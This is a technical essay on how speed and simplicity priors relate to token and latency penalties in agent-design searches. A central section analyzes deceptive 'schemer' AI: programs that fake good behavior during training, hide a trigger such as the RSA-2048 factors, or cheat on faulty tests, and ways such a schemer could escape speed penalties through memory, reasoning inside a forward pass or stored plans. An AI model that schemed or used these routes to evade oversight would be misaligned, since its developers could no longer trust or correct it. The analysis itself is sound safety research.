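Other penalties match no fixed prior. Pan and colleagues measure each design's cost as a fraction of the range in its group, so the ranking of two designs can depend on a third. If their formula gives cost twice the weight of quality, B beats A when only those two are compared. If the group also includes a design that solves 81 percent of tasks at $5 each, A beats both, because its 5 cents is now near the bottom of the cost range. Under a prior, a design's weight doesn't depend on which other designs the search finds.

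The weights in a prior over infinitely many programs must have a finite sum. A penalty on running time alone can't ensure this, because padding a fast program with code that never runs gives infinitely many equally fast programs. This is one reason formal speed priors also penalize length. A design search compares a finite list of candidates, so it can penalize time or tokens alone.

### Logarithmic and linear charges

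Under Kt, doubling the running time adds one bit, whether from 1,000 steps to 2,000 or from one million to two million. A token bill instead grows in proportion to the number of tokens. At $10 per million tokens, with each step counted as one token, the first increase would cost 1 cent and the second $10.

Linear and logarithmic token penalties treat small additions to large designs differently. Suppose a check uses 500 tokens. In a design that otherwise uses 500, the check doubles the total and adds one bit to a logarithmic penalty. In a design that otherwise uses 50,000, it adds only log₂ 1.01, or about 0.014 bits. The check adds half a cent to the bill in both cases, and a linear penalty likewise rises by the same amount in both.

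The two penalties differ even more when converted into priors. A logarithmic penalty gives a weight of 1/*t*, so a program that takes a thousand times as long keeps a thousandth of the weight. A linear penalty of one bit per step gives 2^(−*t*), which falls by a factor of 1,024 when *t* rises from 10 to 20. A speed prior therefore leaves slow programs a real chance, while a linear penalty nearly eliminates them once the extra penalty is large compared with the value of a correct answer.

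Hernández-Orallo carries Kt over to language models in order to write test questions of known difficulty. The model replaces the Turing machine, and a prompt such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" replaces the program. The difficulty of a question is

*c*(*prompt*) + log₂(tokens used),

minimized over prompts that produce the right answer. Here *c* is the length of the prompt in bits, with unlikely words counting for more than predictable ones. The token count includes all of the model's written reasoning. Across twelve models, questions with a higher Kt had lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

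*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) uses a similar measure to value hints. A hint is worth *b* bits if reaching the same result without it would typically take 2^*b* times as many tokens, so a 3-bit hint reduces the tokens needed by a factor of eight. The measure also treats a lower chance of success as equivalent to using more tokens. A model that succeeds one time in eight after 100 tokens of thinking uses 800 tokens per success on average, the same as a model that always succeeds after 800.

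In both of these measures, the logarithm of tokens describes how hard an answer is to find. A developer pays as much for the second million tokens as for the first, so has no reason to take logarithms. The objectives of OneFlow, RoboPhD and MaAS subtract cost itself rather than its logarithm. ParetoSaddler comes closer to Kt because it compares a design's cost with its parent's as a percentage. A 25 percent margin lets the logarithm of cost rise by log₂ 1.25, about 0.32 bits, whether the parent costs a cent or a dollar.

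### How priors fade with data

A simplicity prior applies a fixed penalty, which accumulating evidence can outweigh. Suppose again that each correct answer is worth one bit. If design A solves 6 more tasks per 100 than design B, the evidence favors A by about 0.06 · *n* bits after *n* tasks. If the prior penalizes A by 10 bits, perhaps because the code that runs the tests makes it longer, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of B. The evidence offsets this penalty after about 167 tasks.

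Under a penalty on average cost, by contrast, B's lead grows with the number of tasks. If a dollar is worth two correct answers, A's extra 4 cents per task lowers its score by 0.08 bits per task, more than the 0.06 it gains. The table gives A's lead over B in bits under this penalty, the fixed prior, and a penalty on the logarithm of total spending. The logarithmic penalty on A exceeds B's by log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits, however many tasks they run, because A always spends five times as much.

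| Tasks | No penalty | Fixed 10-bit prior | Logarithm of total spending | Average cost, two answers per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | −9.4 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 6 | −4 | 3.7 | −2 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | 57.7 | −20 |

The penalty on average cost keeps its weight as tasks are added because the search also averages the score. Multiplying *S* − β*C* by the number of tasks, *n*, turns both averages into totals that grow at the same rate. A prior's influence fades as tasks are added, so the developer would have to strengthen the prior with every task to match the penalty, or divide β by *n* to make the penalty fade too. With a fixed β, more tasks still reduce random error in both averages, but they don't change how many dollars a correct answer is worth.

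A prior's influence also fades in formal results on prediction. Schmidhuber describes Solomonoff's guarantee that, for data from any computable source, the Solomonoff prior loses at most a constant number of bits compared with a predictor that knows the source, however long the data. The influence of speed priors fades a little more slowly because running time tends to grow with the amount of data. Filan and colleagues show that the loss of *S*ₖₜ in bits grows at most in proportion to log *n* for sources a program can estimate in polynomial time. If the source is deterministic and a polynomial-time program can compute it, the number of wrong predictions also grows no faster than log *n*, so the error rate approaches zero.

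A running-time penalty can still favor one program over another when both predict equally well. Filan and colleagues prove that if some program prints the data within *f*(*n*) steps, programs whose running time grows faster than *f*(*n*) eventually contribute almost nothing to *S*ₖₜ. Suppose one program needs *n* steps and another needs *n*². The slower program's penalty is about 10 bits larger after 1,000 symbols and about 20 bits larger after a million. If its predictions were consistently better, they would soon make up the difference.

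Borthwick's formula for RoboPhD falls between a prior and an ordinary penalty on average cost, because it converts overspending into a number of wrong answers for the whole batch. In the earlier example with a target of 2 cents, design A's overspend counted as 15 wrong answers. In a batch of 20 tasks, A gains far fewer than 15 correct answers by running the tests. In a batch of 250, it solves 15 more tasks than B, which cancels the penalty, and in larger batches it scores higher than B. With the target and λ fixed, a larger batch therefore makes an expensive design's penalty matter less relative to its accuracy, just as more data would reduce the influence of a prior. To keep the same price per correct answer, a developer has to reduce λ as the batch grows.

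If two programs give the same answers on every task, their likelihoods stay equal, so the prior decides between them however much data comes in. For example, an honest system and a skilled schemer give the same answers during training. A cost penalty also decides between candidates with equal scores, and even a very small β favors the lower-cost one.

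## The argument that speed penalties disfavor deceptive reasoning

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an April 2022 post, examines whether training that favors both short and fast programs would produce an honest system or a schemer. It treats a trained neural network as a short program and assumes that, among programs that perform equally well, training usually picks the one with the best combination of length and speed.

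The post covers only whether training would favor a deceptive program if it could select freely among finished ones. It leaves out another possible route to deception, in which a model picks up a mistaken goal early in training, later discovers that its developers can change that goal, and then behaves well to protect it. Whether this happens depends on the order in which the model learns things, which can't be determined by comparing finished programs.

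### Three programs

The post compares three programs. They share a planner, which simulates possible actions and picks the one that best serves a goal. They also have the same knowledge of the world, including that there is a world outside training. They differ in where the goal comes from.

One example from the comments under the post is a customer-service chatbot. The fast honest program stores a description of what training rewards, such as courteous service. It looks this up and plans a reply. The simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, here making paperclips. With each customer, before planning the same reply, it has to work out that it can make few paperclips now but perhaps many later, that it must get through training first, and that training rewards courteous service.

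The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether it has left training. It serves customers until the test is positive, then starts making paperclips. In the post's example, the program looks in its input for the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Developers can't put those factors into a training task, so they can't trigger the bad behavior in advance.

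| | Fast honest | Simple deceptive | Fast deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored besides the planner and world knowledge | What training rewards | The simplest goal, and code linking the current task to the outside world | What training rewards, the simplest goal, and the test |
| Work besides planning the reply | Looking up what training rewards | Linking the task to the outside world, planning for that world, and working out what training rewards | Running the test and looking up what training rewards |

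The fast deceptive program contains everything in the honest one plus a second goal and a test, so it is both longer and slower. The differences may be slight, but it loses however much length counts relative to time. The simple deceptive program is harder to rule out. If ℓ is length in bits and *t* is running time in steps, it saves

ℓ(rewarded goal) − ℓ(simplest goal) − ℓ(link to outside world)

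bits compared with the honest program, and it spends

*t*(linking) + *t*(planning for outside world) + *t*(working out rewarded goal) − *t*(looking up rewarded goal)

extra steps. It is shorter whenever a description of what training rewards takes more bits than the simplest goal and the linking code together.

An "honest" program here is one that openly pursues any goal that fits the training tasks, so the maze-runner that learned to seek green arrows would qualify. One commenter described an AI that guards diamonds, learns that its trainers check on them through cameras, and starts to fool the cameras. The post's author agreed that the argument doesn't apply to this AI, because it isn't secretly pursuing another goal.

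### The exchange rate between length and time

Suppose each bit of length is worth *g* steps of running time. If the smaller terms are left out, the simple deceptive program can win only if

*g* · ℓ(rewarded goal) > *t*(working out rewarded goal).

In words, storing the goal must cost more than rediscovering it on every task. (The post prints this inequality the other way round, but its argument works only in this direction.)

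As an example, let the honest program be 100 bits longer than the simple deceptive one. The task takes the honest program 20,000 steps, and the deceptive program spends another 500 on working out why and how to behave well. Under a logarithmic time charge, as in Levin's Kt, those 500 steps cost

log₂(20,500 / 20,000) ≈ 0.036 bits.

The deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, which far outweighs the 0.036-bit penalty for its extra running time. The penalty would cancel that advantage only if the deceptive program ran about 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the honest one. Schmidhuber's original speed prior would favor the deceptive program even more, since it counts each bit of length twice.

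A linear penalty of *b* bits per step adds 500*b* bits for the extra reasoning. This exceeds 100 bits only if *b* is above 0.2, meaning that one bit equals fewer than five steps.

| Time charge | Cost of the 500 extra steps | Favored program |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.036 bits | Deceptive, by almost 100 bits |
| 0.1 bits per step | 50 bits | Deceptive, by 50 bits |
| 0.2 bits per step | 100 bits | Neither |
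| 0.4 bits per step | 200 bits | Honest, by 100 bits |

The threshold also depends on whether the penalty covers one task or many. A program's length counts once, but the simple deceptive program repeats its reasoning on every task. If the penalty covers total time over 1,000 tasks, the extra reasoning adds 500,000 steps, and any linear penalty above 0.0002 bits per step favors the honest program. A logarithmic penalty on total time stays at 0.036 bits, because the deceptive program takes 2.5 percent longer however many tasks there are.

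The argument therefore shows that some speed penalties would favor honesty, but not which ones. Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, calls this hardly comforting if nobody knows how to find the right penalty. Penalizing circuit size would avoid having to choose an exchange rate, but Hubinger knew of no clear reason why the balance built into circuit size would be right for preventing deception.

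### Storing a goal or working it out

The post's author suspects that most reasonable exchange rates favor the honest program, because a search for a fact has to consider wrong answers along the way. For example, a board-game program with a stored sense of which moves look promising needs to examine far fewer positions than one without it. In chess, only an exponential increase in computing power could make up for the absence of a few years of human improvements to the software.

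These examples show that stored knowledge can save a lot of time, but they don't show how heavily training penalizes an extra bit or step. In the example above, storing the goal saves 500 steps under either penalty, and the logarithmic penalty counts that saving as 0.036 bits.

One commenter argued that the extra time deception takes would shrink as planners improved. A capable chatbot has to understand what its customers and trainers want to do its job, so a deceptive one would learn what training rewards with little extra work. The author replied that an honest program could also use this understanding, storing an instruction such as "do whatever people here seem to want" instead of a long description of good service. The deceptive paperclip-maker would have to make the same inference about what people want, and would also have to work out that acting on it would help it make paperclips.

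This reply removes much of the deceptive program's advantage in length, but easier inference also leaves less extra reasoning for a speed penalty to act on. The commenter had earlier objected that a fixed goal takes fewer words to state than the goal of finding out what the environment calls for, but came to agree that a deceptive program must be either slower or more complex than the honest one. A slower but shorter program could still win. If it saves 10 bits and the remaining extra reasoning takes 50 steps, a linear speed penalty would again have to exceed 0.2 bits per step to favor the honest program.

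Another commenter doubted that training produces a general planner with a separate slot for the goal. In a real network, the goal and the skills that serve it may be too entangled to count separately. The author used the three programs only to identify trends and did not expect real networks to look like them. If goals consist of many entangled habits, a deceptive system would have to store habits for its own goal as well as those it needs for training, which could make the deceptive program longer as well as slower.

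### Memory across tasks

The simple deceptive program pays for its reasoning on every task because it starts each one from scratch. If it had a memory that lasted from one task to the next, it could work out once that it should do what training rewards, save that conclusion, and look it up afterwards. Spread over *n* tasks, with a lookup time of *r* steps, the extra time per task would be

500/*n* + *r*.

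For 1,000 tasks and a two-step lookup, this comes to 2.5 steps. A linear penalty on time per task would then favor honesty only if it exceeded 40 bits per step, which is 200 times the original threshold.

Hubinger and the post's author both regard this as a serious weakness. The post recommends that developers avoid memory across tasks, apart from the network's weights, though many agent designs now include it. A commenter suggested that a speed penalty could still apply within a single long episode, for instance by penalizing a chess program for its thinking time on each move. But a program with memory could do its scheming during one move and look up the result on the rest, where it would be penalized only for the lookup.

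Two considerations limit how much a deceptive program gains by saving its conclusions in memory. Carlsmith (2023) notes in *Scheming AIs* that a saved conclusion starts to resemble information stored in the network's weights. If the saved note uses 100 bits to describe what training rewards, and the penalty counts memory as part of the program, the deceptive program loses its length advantage. This doesn't hold if the penalty excludes memory. Carlsmith also points out that a schemer may need to check repeatedly whether the time has come to act on its real goal. Saving the decision to behave well doesn't remove the need for this check, because the answer depends on the schemer's current situation.

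### Programs that search for other programs

The idea that speed rules out deception is older than the three-program argument. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", his term for a system that solves the problem only because that serves its own goals. Such a system has to work out whether to predict well before it predicts anything. A smaller circuit could skip that step and always predict well.

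Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit would be safe but could not prove it. A natural proof would show how to turn any daemon into a smaller circuit that does the same work. However, the daemon's own goal and its useful work might be so scrambled together that no efficient procedure could separate them. Christiano also thought the question had little direct practical importance, since almost all realistic learning methods strongly favor simplicity, but that an answer would help with more important problems.

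Hubinger (2019) argued the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Suppose a system faces many different problems, such as sorting images into categories it has never seen, with a few labeled examples each time. The fastest way to handle all of them may be to learn a new method for each problem and then run it. A fast search takes the first method that works, which is likely to be simple to specify. Alignment researchers suspect simple methods of deception more than any others, so a fast system could find and run a deceptive program.

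The formal version starts with *m* tasks. Let π be the smallest circuit whose average score on them is at least *B*. The proof assumes that π searches for a method on each task and then runs it, and that on one task it finds a deceptive method. Next, combine the tasks into a single large one that picks one of the *m* at random and plays it through. The expected score of any circuit on this combined task is

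*V*(circuit) = (1/*m*) · Σ*V*ᵢ(circuit),

where *V*ᵢ is its score on task *i*. This is the same average as before, so a circuit reaches *B* on the combined task exactly when it reaches *B* on average over the separate tasks. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore π, and π behaves deceptively whenever the bad task comes up.

The algebra is sound, but readers disagreed about how much it proves. One commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property. It shows only that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, the smallest circuit for some single task has it too. Hubinger agreed that the result was general and replied that the story about learning was meant to make the assumptions plausible. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* did not fully accept the proof either.

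Another commenter questioned whether the fastest circuit would learn at all. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly, but the smallest circuit could contain the finished method, so the pressure that removes scheming should also remove the search for a method. Hubinger answered that a circuit with a stored method for every problem grows as the number of problems grows, while a learning procedure does not. For example, a step-by-step descent can find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, and a table of answers for enough such curves would need a larger circuit than the descent. The commenter agreed that a table would lose but still expected a set of good shortcuts to beat a general learning procedure.

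The proof therefore doesn't show that any realistic task has a deceptive fastest solution. It does identify a gap in the speed argument, because penalizing a program's own running time need not make it favor fast programs when it searches for them. The cost term in Li and colleagues' Agent-UCT leaves a similar gap, since it applies only to the search for a design. Hubinger concluded that time penalties could be part of a solution but not all of it. He later wrote in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that simplicity priors may have the same problem, because the simplest search procedure might not look for the simplest programs.

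### The performance cost of speed

A strong speed penalty can also make programs worse at their tasks by favoring stored answers, which are of little use on new problems. At 0.2 bits per step, a program can add up to 2,000 bits of stored answers without worsening its total score if they cut its running time from 20,000 steps to 10,000.

Hubinger gives the example of a program that simulates balls bouncing in a box. Suppose the balls in the training data collide only with their near neighbors. The shortest program applies one collision rule to every pair of balls. A faster program checks only neighbors, and it fails once the balls start to mix. More varied training data would fix this particular error, since the faster program would then get some training examples wrong.

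Hubinger's main evidence is double descent, a pattern in how neural networks perform on new data as they get larger. Performance improves with size at first, then worsens as networks begin to fit accidents in the training data. It is worst at about the size that just allows a network to fit all of the training data, and it improves again beyond that. A larger network needs more computation per answer, so choosing the fastest network that fits the training data means choosing the smallest one that does, which is the size that performs worst on new data.

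Hubinger himself replies that double descent concerns a network's total size, whereas a penalty could apply to its depth, the number of layers that must run one after another. Networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so developers could penalize depth heavily with little loss of performance. A commenter added that double descent experiments vary a network's width, which barely changes how long it takes to run. Carlsmith also reports researcher Rohin Shah's point that current models don't fit their training data exactly. The evidence therefore counts mainly against penalties on total computation, and only where training fits the data completely.

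*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* responds with a training method. Its author believes that a moderate speed penalty would do little harm to performance and that developers could find such a penalty by experiment. They would first train the network with a small number of passes over its input before each action. If it performed badly, they would allow one more pass and train it further, repeating this until it performed well.

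This method replaces the exchange rate with a hard limit. Suppose each pass gives the network 1,000 steps. The honest program in the example then needs 20 passes and the deceptive one needs 21, so developers who raise the limit one pass at a time reach the honest program first, however much shorter the deceptive one is. If each pass gives 3,000 steps, both programs need seven passes, and the deceptive one wins because it is shorter. The tasks also have to use the whole limit. On an easy task that takes 10,000 steps, the deceptive program could fit its 500 steps of scheming well within the limit.

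Developers have a reason of their own to keep the number of passes low. With a total budget of *T* passes, going from *k* to *k* + 1 passes per task reduces the number of training tasks by

*T*/*k* − *T*/(*k* + 1) = *T*/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

With a budget of a million passes, going from 20 to 21 passes per task leaves about 2,400 fewer tasks to learn from. Longer thinking may also bring diminishing returns. The post cites a 2021 study of simple board games in which a program with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of its games.

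Hubinger remained skeptical that a speed prior could solve alignment by itself. He thought a stronger bias toward speed would probably make systems safer but might also make them less competitive, and he was unsure whether this was a good use of developers' limited willingness to sacrifice performance.

### How large the two effects are

Carlsmith tries to estimate the sizes of the speed and simplicity effects. A schemer has to decide to behave well in training and check whether it can safely stop. Some schemers would also sabotage their developers, for example by planting flaws in code, and would have to hide the sabotage. Carlsmith expects the decision to be fairly easy. Checking is harder if developers set traps that look like chances to escape. Sabotage requires still more thought and can directly lower the schemer's reward.

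The simplicity estimate starts from a model with a trillion parameters. If at most 1 percent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, then each takes at most

(0.01 · 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters,

or a millionth of the model. A schemer with a very simple goal could save at most that much by leaving honesty out of its goal.

But a schemer that imitates honesty must understand it, so it also has to represent the concept. The honest model then needs extra parameters only to point to that concept as its goal. Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts it could use as goals (about a million billion), so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the honest model needs at most about 50 more parameters than a schemer, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

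For speed, Carlsmith imagines a network that takes at most 10,000 sequential steps per input and a schemer that needs at least ten of them to decide to behave well. Ten steps are about 0.1 percent of the available computation, while the larger of the two simplicity estimates is about 0.0001 percent of the model, a thousand times smaller. Carlsmith concludes that the speed disadvantage probably outweighs the simplicity advantage.

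This conclusion depends on comparing percentages, and assumes that losing 1 percent of a model's computation hurts about as much as losing 1 percent of its parameters. Comparing bits can give the opposite result. Adding ten steps to 10,000 increases a logarithmic speed penalty by about 0.0014 bits, far less than the 50 bits a schemer might save. A linear penalty would have to exceed 5 bits per step to favor honesty. Percentages make sense if length and speed matter because a model can use parameters and steps to earn more reward, which is the account of simplicity that Carlsmith finds most compelling. Bits make sense if training is inherently biased toward short programs. Neither calculation is based on a measurement of the tradeoff between length and speed in training.

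Carlsmith calls the estimate hazy and lists several ways it could fail. The network might scheme in parallel with useful work and lose no time, or save its decision in memory. A difference of 0.1 percent could also matter less than other factors, such as when developers stop training or how much space they give a model to write out its reasoning. Developers could enlarge the speed disadvantage by putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, or designing traps that take more thought to recognize, but taken too far, these measures would amount to using less capable models.

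### Reward-seekers and narrow drives

The three-program argument compares a schemer with a program that openly pursues what training rewards, but a model might also do well in training for other reasons. The behavioral selection model from December 2025 compares schemers with reward-seekers, which want high scores for their own sake, and with collections of narrow drives, such as closing every bracket or making tests pass. All three could earn the maximum reward in training.

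Suppose a coding model faces a faulty test that accepts only a wrong answer. A schemer might reason that it wants power later, so it must survive training, which requires a high reward, which depends on passing the test. A reward-seeker starts from the reward, and a model that just wants to make tests pass starts from the test. All three write the same wrong code, but the schemer takes the most reasoning steps and the test-passing model takes the fewest.

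A speed penalty would therefore favor reward-seekers over schemers, and narrow drives over both. A simplicity prior may instead favor a general motive, because one such motive can cover every situation with fewer parameters than a long list of drives. Varied training also disfavors narrow drives. When a model meets a kind of task that none of its drives cover, a general motive still gives it a goal, and training reinforces that motive.

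Selection against schemers would probably reduce the most serious risk, since an AI with almost any long-term goal has reason to seek power after training. But it would not make the model honest in the everyday sense. A reward-seeker would probably keep following the incentives it met, which may make it easier to control, but it would cheat on a faulty test whenever cheating raised its reward. A model with narrow drives could do almost anything, from behaving much as it did in training to seeking power, depending on the drives.

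A schemer could also save time by handling ordinary tasks by habit and reasoning about its long-term goal only when something unusual happened. If it spent 500 steps on that reasoning in one task out of a hundred, it would average only 5 extra steps per task.

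## What a token or latency penalty charges for and what it leaves free

The argument for speed penalties assumes a penalty on every step a program runs and every bit it stores. A design search measures only token cost and latency, and much of what a model does affects neither.

### Output tokens as running time

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it runs once through all its layers (a forward pass), then adds that token to the text and repeats. A 4,000-token answer takes 4,000 passes in sequence, so the number of output tokens is a reasonable measure of running time.

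In *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), measured time was roughly proportional to the number of output tokens on the slowest chain of calls. The paper timed seven methods, ranging from a single prompt to teams of cooperating agents, on four benchmarks, all with the same small model. Dividing the time by the tokens gives 16 to 22 milliseconds per token in all 28 cases, although the total times range from under 3 seconds to almost 3 minutes.

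### Prompt tokens as description length

Prompts are part of an agent's program, so penalizing their length resembles penalizing description length. But under a simplicity prior, each bit of a program counts once, while a provider bills for the prompt at every call. Instructions of *s* tokens add *s* · *k* input tokens per task in a design that makes *k* calls, so a 300-token set of instructions adds 300 tokens with one call and 6,000 with twenty.

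Caching brings the charge closer to a true length penalty. An older price list from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets the price of storing a prompt for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal input price and the price of rereading it at 0.1 times. Twenty calls in quick succession then cost

1.25 + 19 · 0.1 = 3.15

times the price of sending the prompt once, instead of 20 times. Design searches can find ways to use this discount. The designs that Pan and colleagues evolved remind the agent of its remaining budget as it works. They put the reminders at the end of tool results, so the start of the prompt stays the same and the provider can reuse it.

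The price list also sets an exchange rate between length and time, which the argument about deceptive programs left open. At the GPT-5.5 prices that Pan and colleagues used, a million tokens cost $5 as fresh input, $0.50 as cached input and $30 as output, so writing one token costs as much as reading 6 fresh tokens or 60 cached ones. For GLM-5.2, the other model they tested, writing one token costs as much as reading about 3 fresh tokens or 17 cached ones. Artificial Analysis' *프롬프트 캐싱*, a Korean-language comparison of cache prices, lists prices for the newer GPT-6 Astra that give ratios of 5 and 50. These rates come from commercial price lists, and there is no reason to expect them to fall in the range that would favor honest programs.

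A token penalty also doesn't apply to any part of the program that the model never reads. An agent's ordinary code runs on the developer's computer and uses no tokens, however long it is. In the four RoboPhD runs that Borthwick tracked in detail, the code grew at every stage measured, in one case from 20 lines to 1,062 and in another from 72 to 1,861. A simplicity prior over whole programs would have penalized that growth. A token penalty may even encourage it, because a step written in code no longer needs a call to the model. One of the cheapest RoboPhD agents, which searches for scientific papers, calls a small model at most twice per query and does the rest with about a thousand lines of code and free search tools.

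### Total tokens, latency and circuits

Total tokens loosely resemble the size of a circuit, and latency resembles its depth. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) makes this comparison exact for an idealized team of language-model agents. It represents the team's work as a graph. Each node is one agent at one time step, and each arrow is either a token the agent writes for itself or a message to another agent. The graph's size is the number of nodes and represents total computation. Its depth is the length of the longest path and represents wall-clock time.

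They prove that a single agent can do the work of any such team with the same size, up to a constant factor, by simulating the members in turn. Splitting up a task therefore can't save much total computation, but it can save time. With *w* agents,

depth ≥ size/*w*.

Some tasks come close to this limit. For example, one agent needs about 1,024 steps to work out the position in a game after 1,024 moves. Sixteen agents can each summarize the effect of 64 moves and then combine their summaries in pairs, which takes about 64 + 4 = 68 steps. Extra agents save no time on other tasks, such as finding the friend of someone's boss, because an agent has to learn who the boss is before any agent can look up the friend.

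In this model, a charge on total computation would be roughly neutral between one agent and sixteen, while a latency charge would strongly favor sixteen. Real teams also pay to read their prompts. *PACE* (2026), which compares teams of agents with single agents given the same resources, calculates the tokens left for each call as

(*B* − Σ*C*ₖ)/(*K* · *T*),

where *B* is the total budget, *K* the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds and *C*ₖ what agent *k* spends on instructions and repeated messages. With a budget of 20,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of such overhead per agent, a single agent has 19,000 left for one long answer. Five agents working for two rounds have 1,500 per call.

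Suppose a design makes five attempts at a problem in parallel, each 4,000 tokens long, and picks the most common answer. It generates 20,000 output tokens but takes little longer than one attempt. Shi and colleagues measured a method of this kind and found that five attempts and a final choice cost about 4 to 6 times as much as a single attempt and took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The extra time is expected because the design has to wait for the slowest attempt and then compare the answers.

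A latency penalty thus leaves work free if it runs alongside something slower. Shi and colleagues build this into their own system, LAMaS, which learns to assemble a team of agents for each query. It assigns each step *o* a share of the latency penalty equal to

*w*(*o*) = ℓ(*o*)/*T*,

where *T* is the total time and ℓ(*o*) the time of the longest chain that includes the step. In a 10-second run, a step on the slowest chain gets the full penalty and a step whose longest chain takes 4 seconds gets 40 percent of it. When Shi and colleagues charged all steps equally instead, the resulting systems were 9 to 12 percent slower and about one percentage point less accurate.

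| Formal measure | Closest charge in a design search | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Output tokens | A token costs the same whatever the model computes while producing it |
| Program length | Prompt tokens | The provider bills for them at every call, and code the model never reads is free |
| Circuit size | Total tokens | The count leaves out the model's weights and the work done by tools |
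| Circuit depth | Latency | The clock also includes slow tools and busy servers |

### Frozen weights

The largest part of an agent's description is its model, which may have trillions of weights. A design search doesn't penalize the length of those weights, and it can't edit them, only the program around the model. Any goals the model has are therefore the same in every design that uses it, and the search can't replace a scheming model with an honest one the way training might.

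Suppose a model writes 500 tokens about its long-term interests on every call. The penalty for those tokens is the same for all designs that make the same number of calls, so it doesn't affect how those designs rank against each other. The penalty favors designs that make fewer calls, but the model inside them has the same goals.

The search can change how the model acts on its goals, because prompts affect behavior. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, schemed in some contexts but rarely in others. One prompt edit might remove whatever triggers the 500 tokens of reasoning. Another might tell the model to answer without explanation, which could remove the written reasoning but not the intention behind it. If both edits save 500 tokens and leave the score unchanged, a token penalty rewards them equally.

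A search that chooses among several models also selects among different sets of weights. If two of the nine models available to RoboPhD had the same accuracy and price per token, but one wrote 500 extra tokens of scheming per task, a penalty could favor the other. At GPT-5.5's output price, the difference would be 1.5 cents per task. In practice, the tenfold spread in the models' prices would usually matter more.

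### Computation inside a forward pass

A model may not need to write anything down to scheme. Carlsmith imagines a schemer that decides to behave well in about ten sequential steps. If those steps happen inside a forward pass, they add no tokens, because the model has to run that pass to produce its next token anyway. They also add no latency if the pass takes the same time whatever the model computes in it.

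Carlsmith counts these steps as a disadvantage because training could shift that computation to the task. A design search that keeps the weights frozen can't do this. Its penalty affects only deliberation too long for the model to do without writing it down. How long that is depends on the model, since models can do some reasoning without written text.

### Stored plans

When an agent does have to write out its reasoning, storing the result makes reusing it much cheaper. Suppose a model takes 500 tokens to conclude that it should behave well for now. At the GPT-5.5 prices above, repeating that reasoning costs 1.5 cents per task. If the agent saves the conclusion as a 100-token note, reading the note costs 0.05 cents as fresh input (30 times less) or 0.005 cents from the cache (300 times less).

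Developers already store ordinary plans to save money. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) extracts reusable plans from the records of finished tasks and adapts them to new tasks. On five sets of tasks, this cut costs by about 50 percent and latency by 27 percent on average, while keeping almost 97 percent of the best accuracy. Adding memory can therefore improve a design's score in a cost-aware search, even though *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* advises against memory across tasks because such memory weakens the speed argument.

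A developer can forbid some kinds of storage. Borthwick, for example, doesn't let RoboPhD's paper-finding agents carry search results from one query to the next. But the meta-agent can still reason at length while designing an agent and write its conclusions into the code. The developer pays for that reasoning once, and it never appears in the agent's cost per task. Early in the project, one meta-agent read results from earlier runs to learn which strategies had worked. Borthwick wanted each run to be self-contained, so later meta-agents could see only data from their own run.

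### Spending below the threshold

RoboPhD applies no penalty while an agent's average cost stays below the target τ, and this allowance can be large compared with the thinking a schemer might need. Its most accurate agent on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, had a target of 12.7 cents per problem and spent 5.4. It could have spent the remaining 7.3 cents on about 2,400 more GPT-5.5 output tokens per problem without penalty. In the 23 runs where Borthwick set a steep penalty, the final agents used between 2.5 and 99 percent of their allowance.

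### Prior or selection pressure

In a comment on the December 2025 post about the behavioral selection model, one reader asked whether a speed prior is a prior at all. The reader argued that slowness can count against a way of thinking only by lowering the reward, which would make speed a selection pressure. The post's author agreed that this better describes some forms of speed preference, such as a length penalty, which reduces the reward for longer output.

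Two other forms of speed prior don't work through reward. A network's depth sets a hard limit on how many steps it can take in sequence within one forward pass. The way training adjusts the weights might also favor shorter sequences, even when longer ones would fit within that depth and earn the same reward.

Token and latency penalties in a design search are selection pressures in this sense. Once every design's token use or latency has been measured, subtracting a penalty for it from the design's score ranks the designs exactly as some prior would. But the penalty depends on what a design did on particular tasks. If a model reasons about its long-term goals on one task in a hundred, a random batch of 20 tasks has an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) of containing no such task, and then the penalty doesn't reflect that reasoning at all. A prior on program length would penalize the stored goals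 whether or not the model ever used them.

The penalty also compares only designs that the meta-agent has written, so the meta-agent's habits act much like a prior. Instructions can influence these habits. Pan and colleagues ask for three plans to improve each design, one focused on cost, one on performance and one on a balance between them. Borthwick instead tells the meta-agent to put the score first. Both instructions affect which programs the search considers before it measures any program's cost. The two forms of speed preference that don't depend on reward took effect even earlier, when developers built and trained the model.

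### The strength of the pressure

A selection pressure also has to compete with chance. If RoboPhD's λ, the average overspend that counts as one error, is a tenth of τ and a batch has 20 tasks, an agent that exceeds the target by 2 percent loses

(100/20) · (0.02τ / 0.1τ) = 1 point out of 100.

The accuracy score varies by much more than this. If an agent solves 80 percent of tasks in the long run, its score on 20 random tasks has a standard error of

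100 · √(0.8 · 0.2/20) ≈ 9 points.

The difference between two such agents on separate batches has a standard error of about 13 points, so a one-point penalty would rarely change the result of a single comparison.

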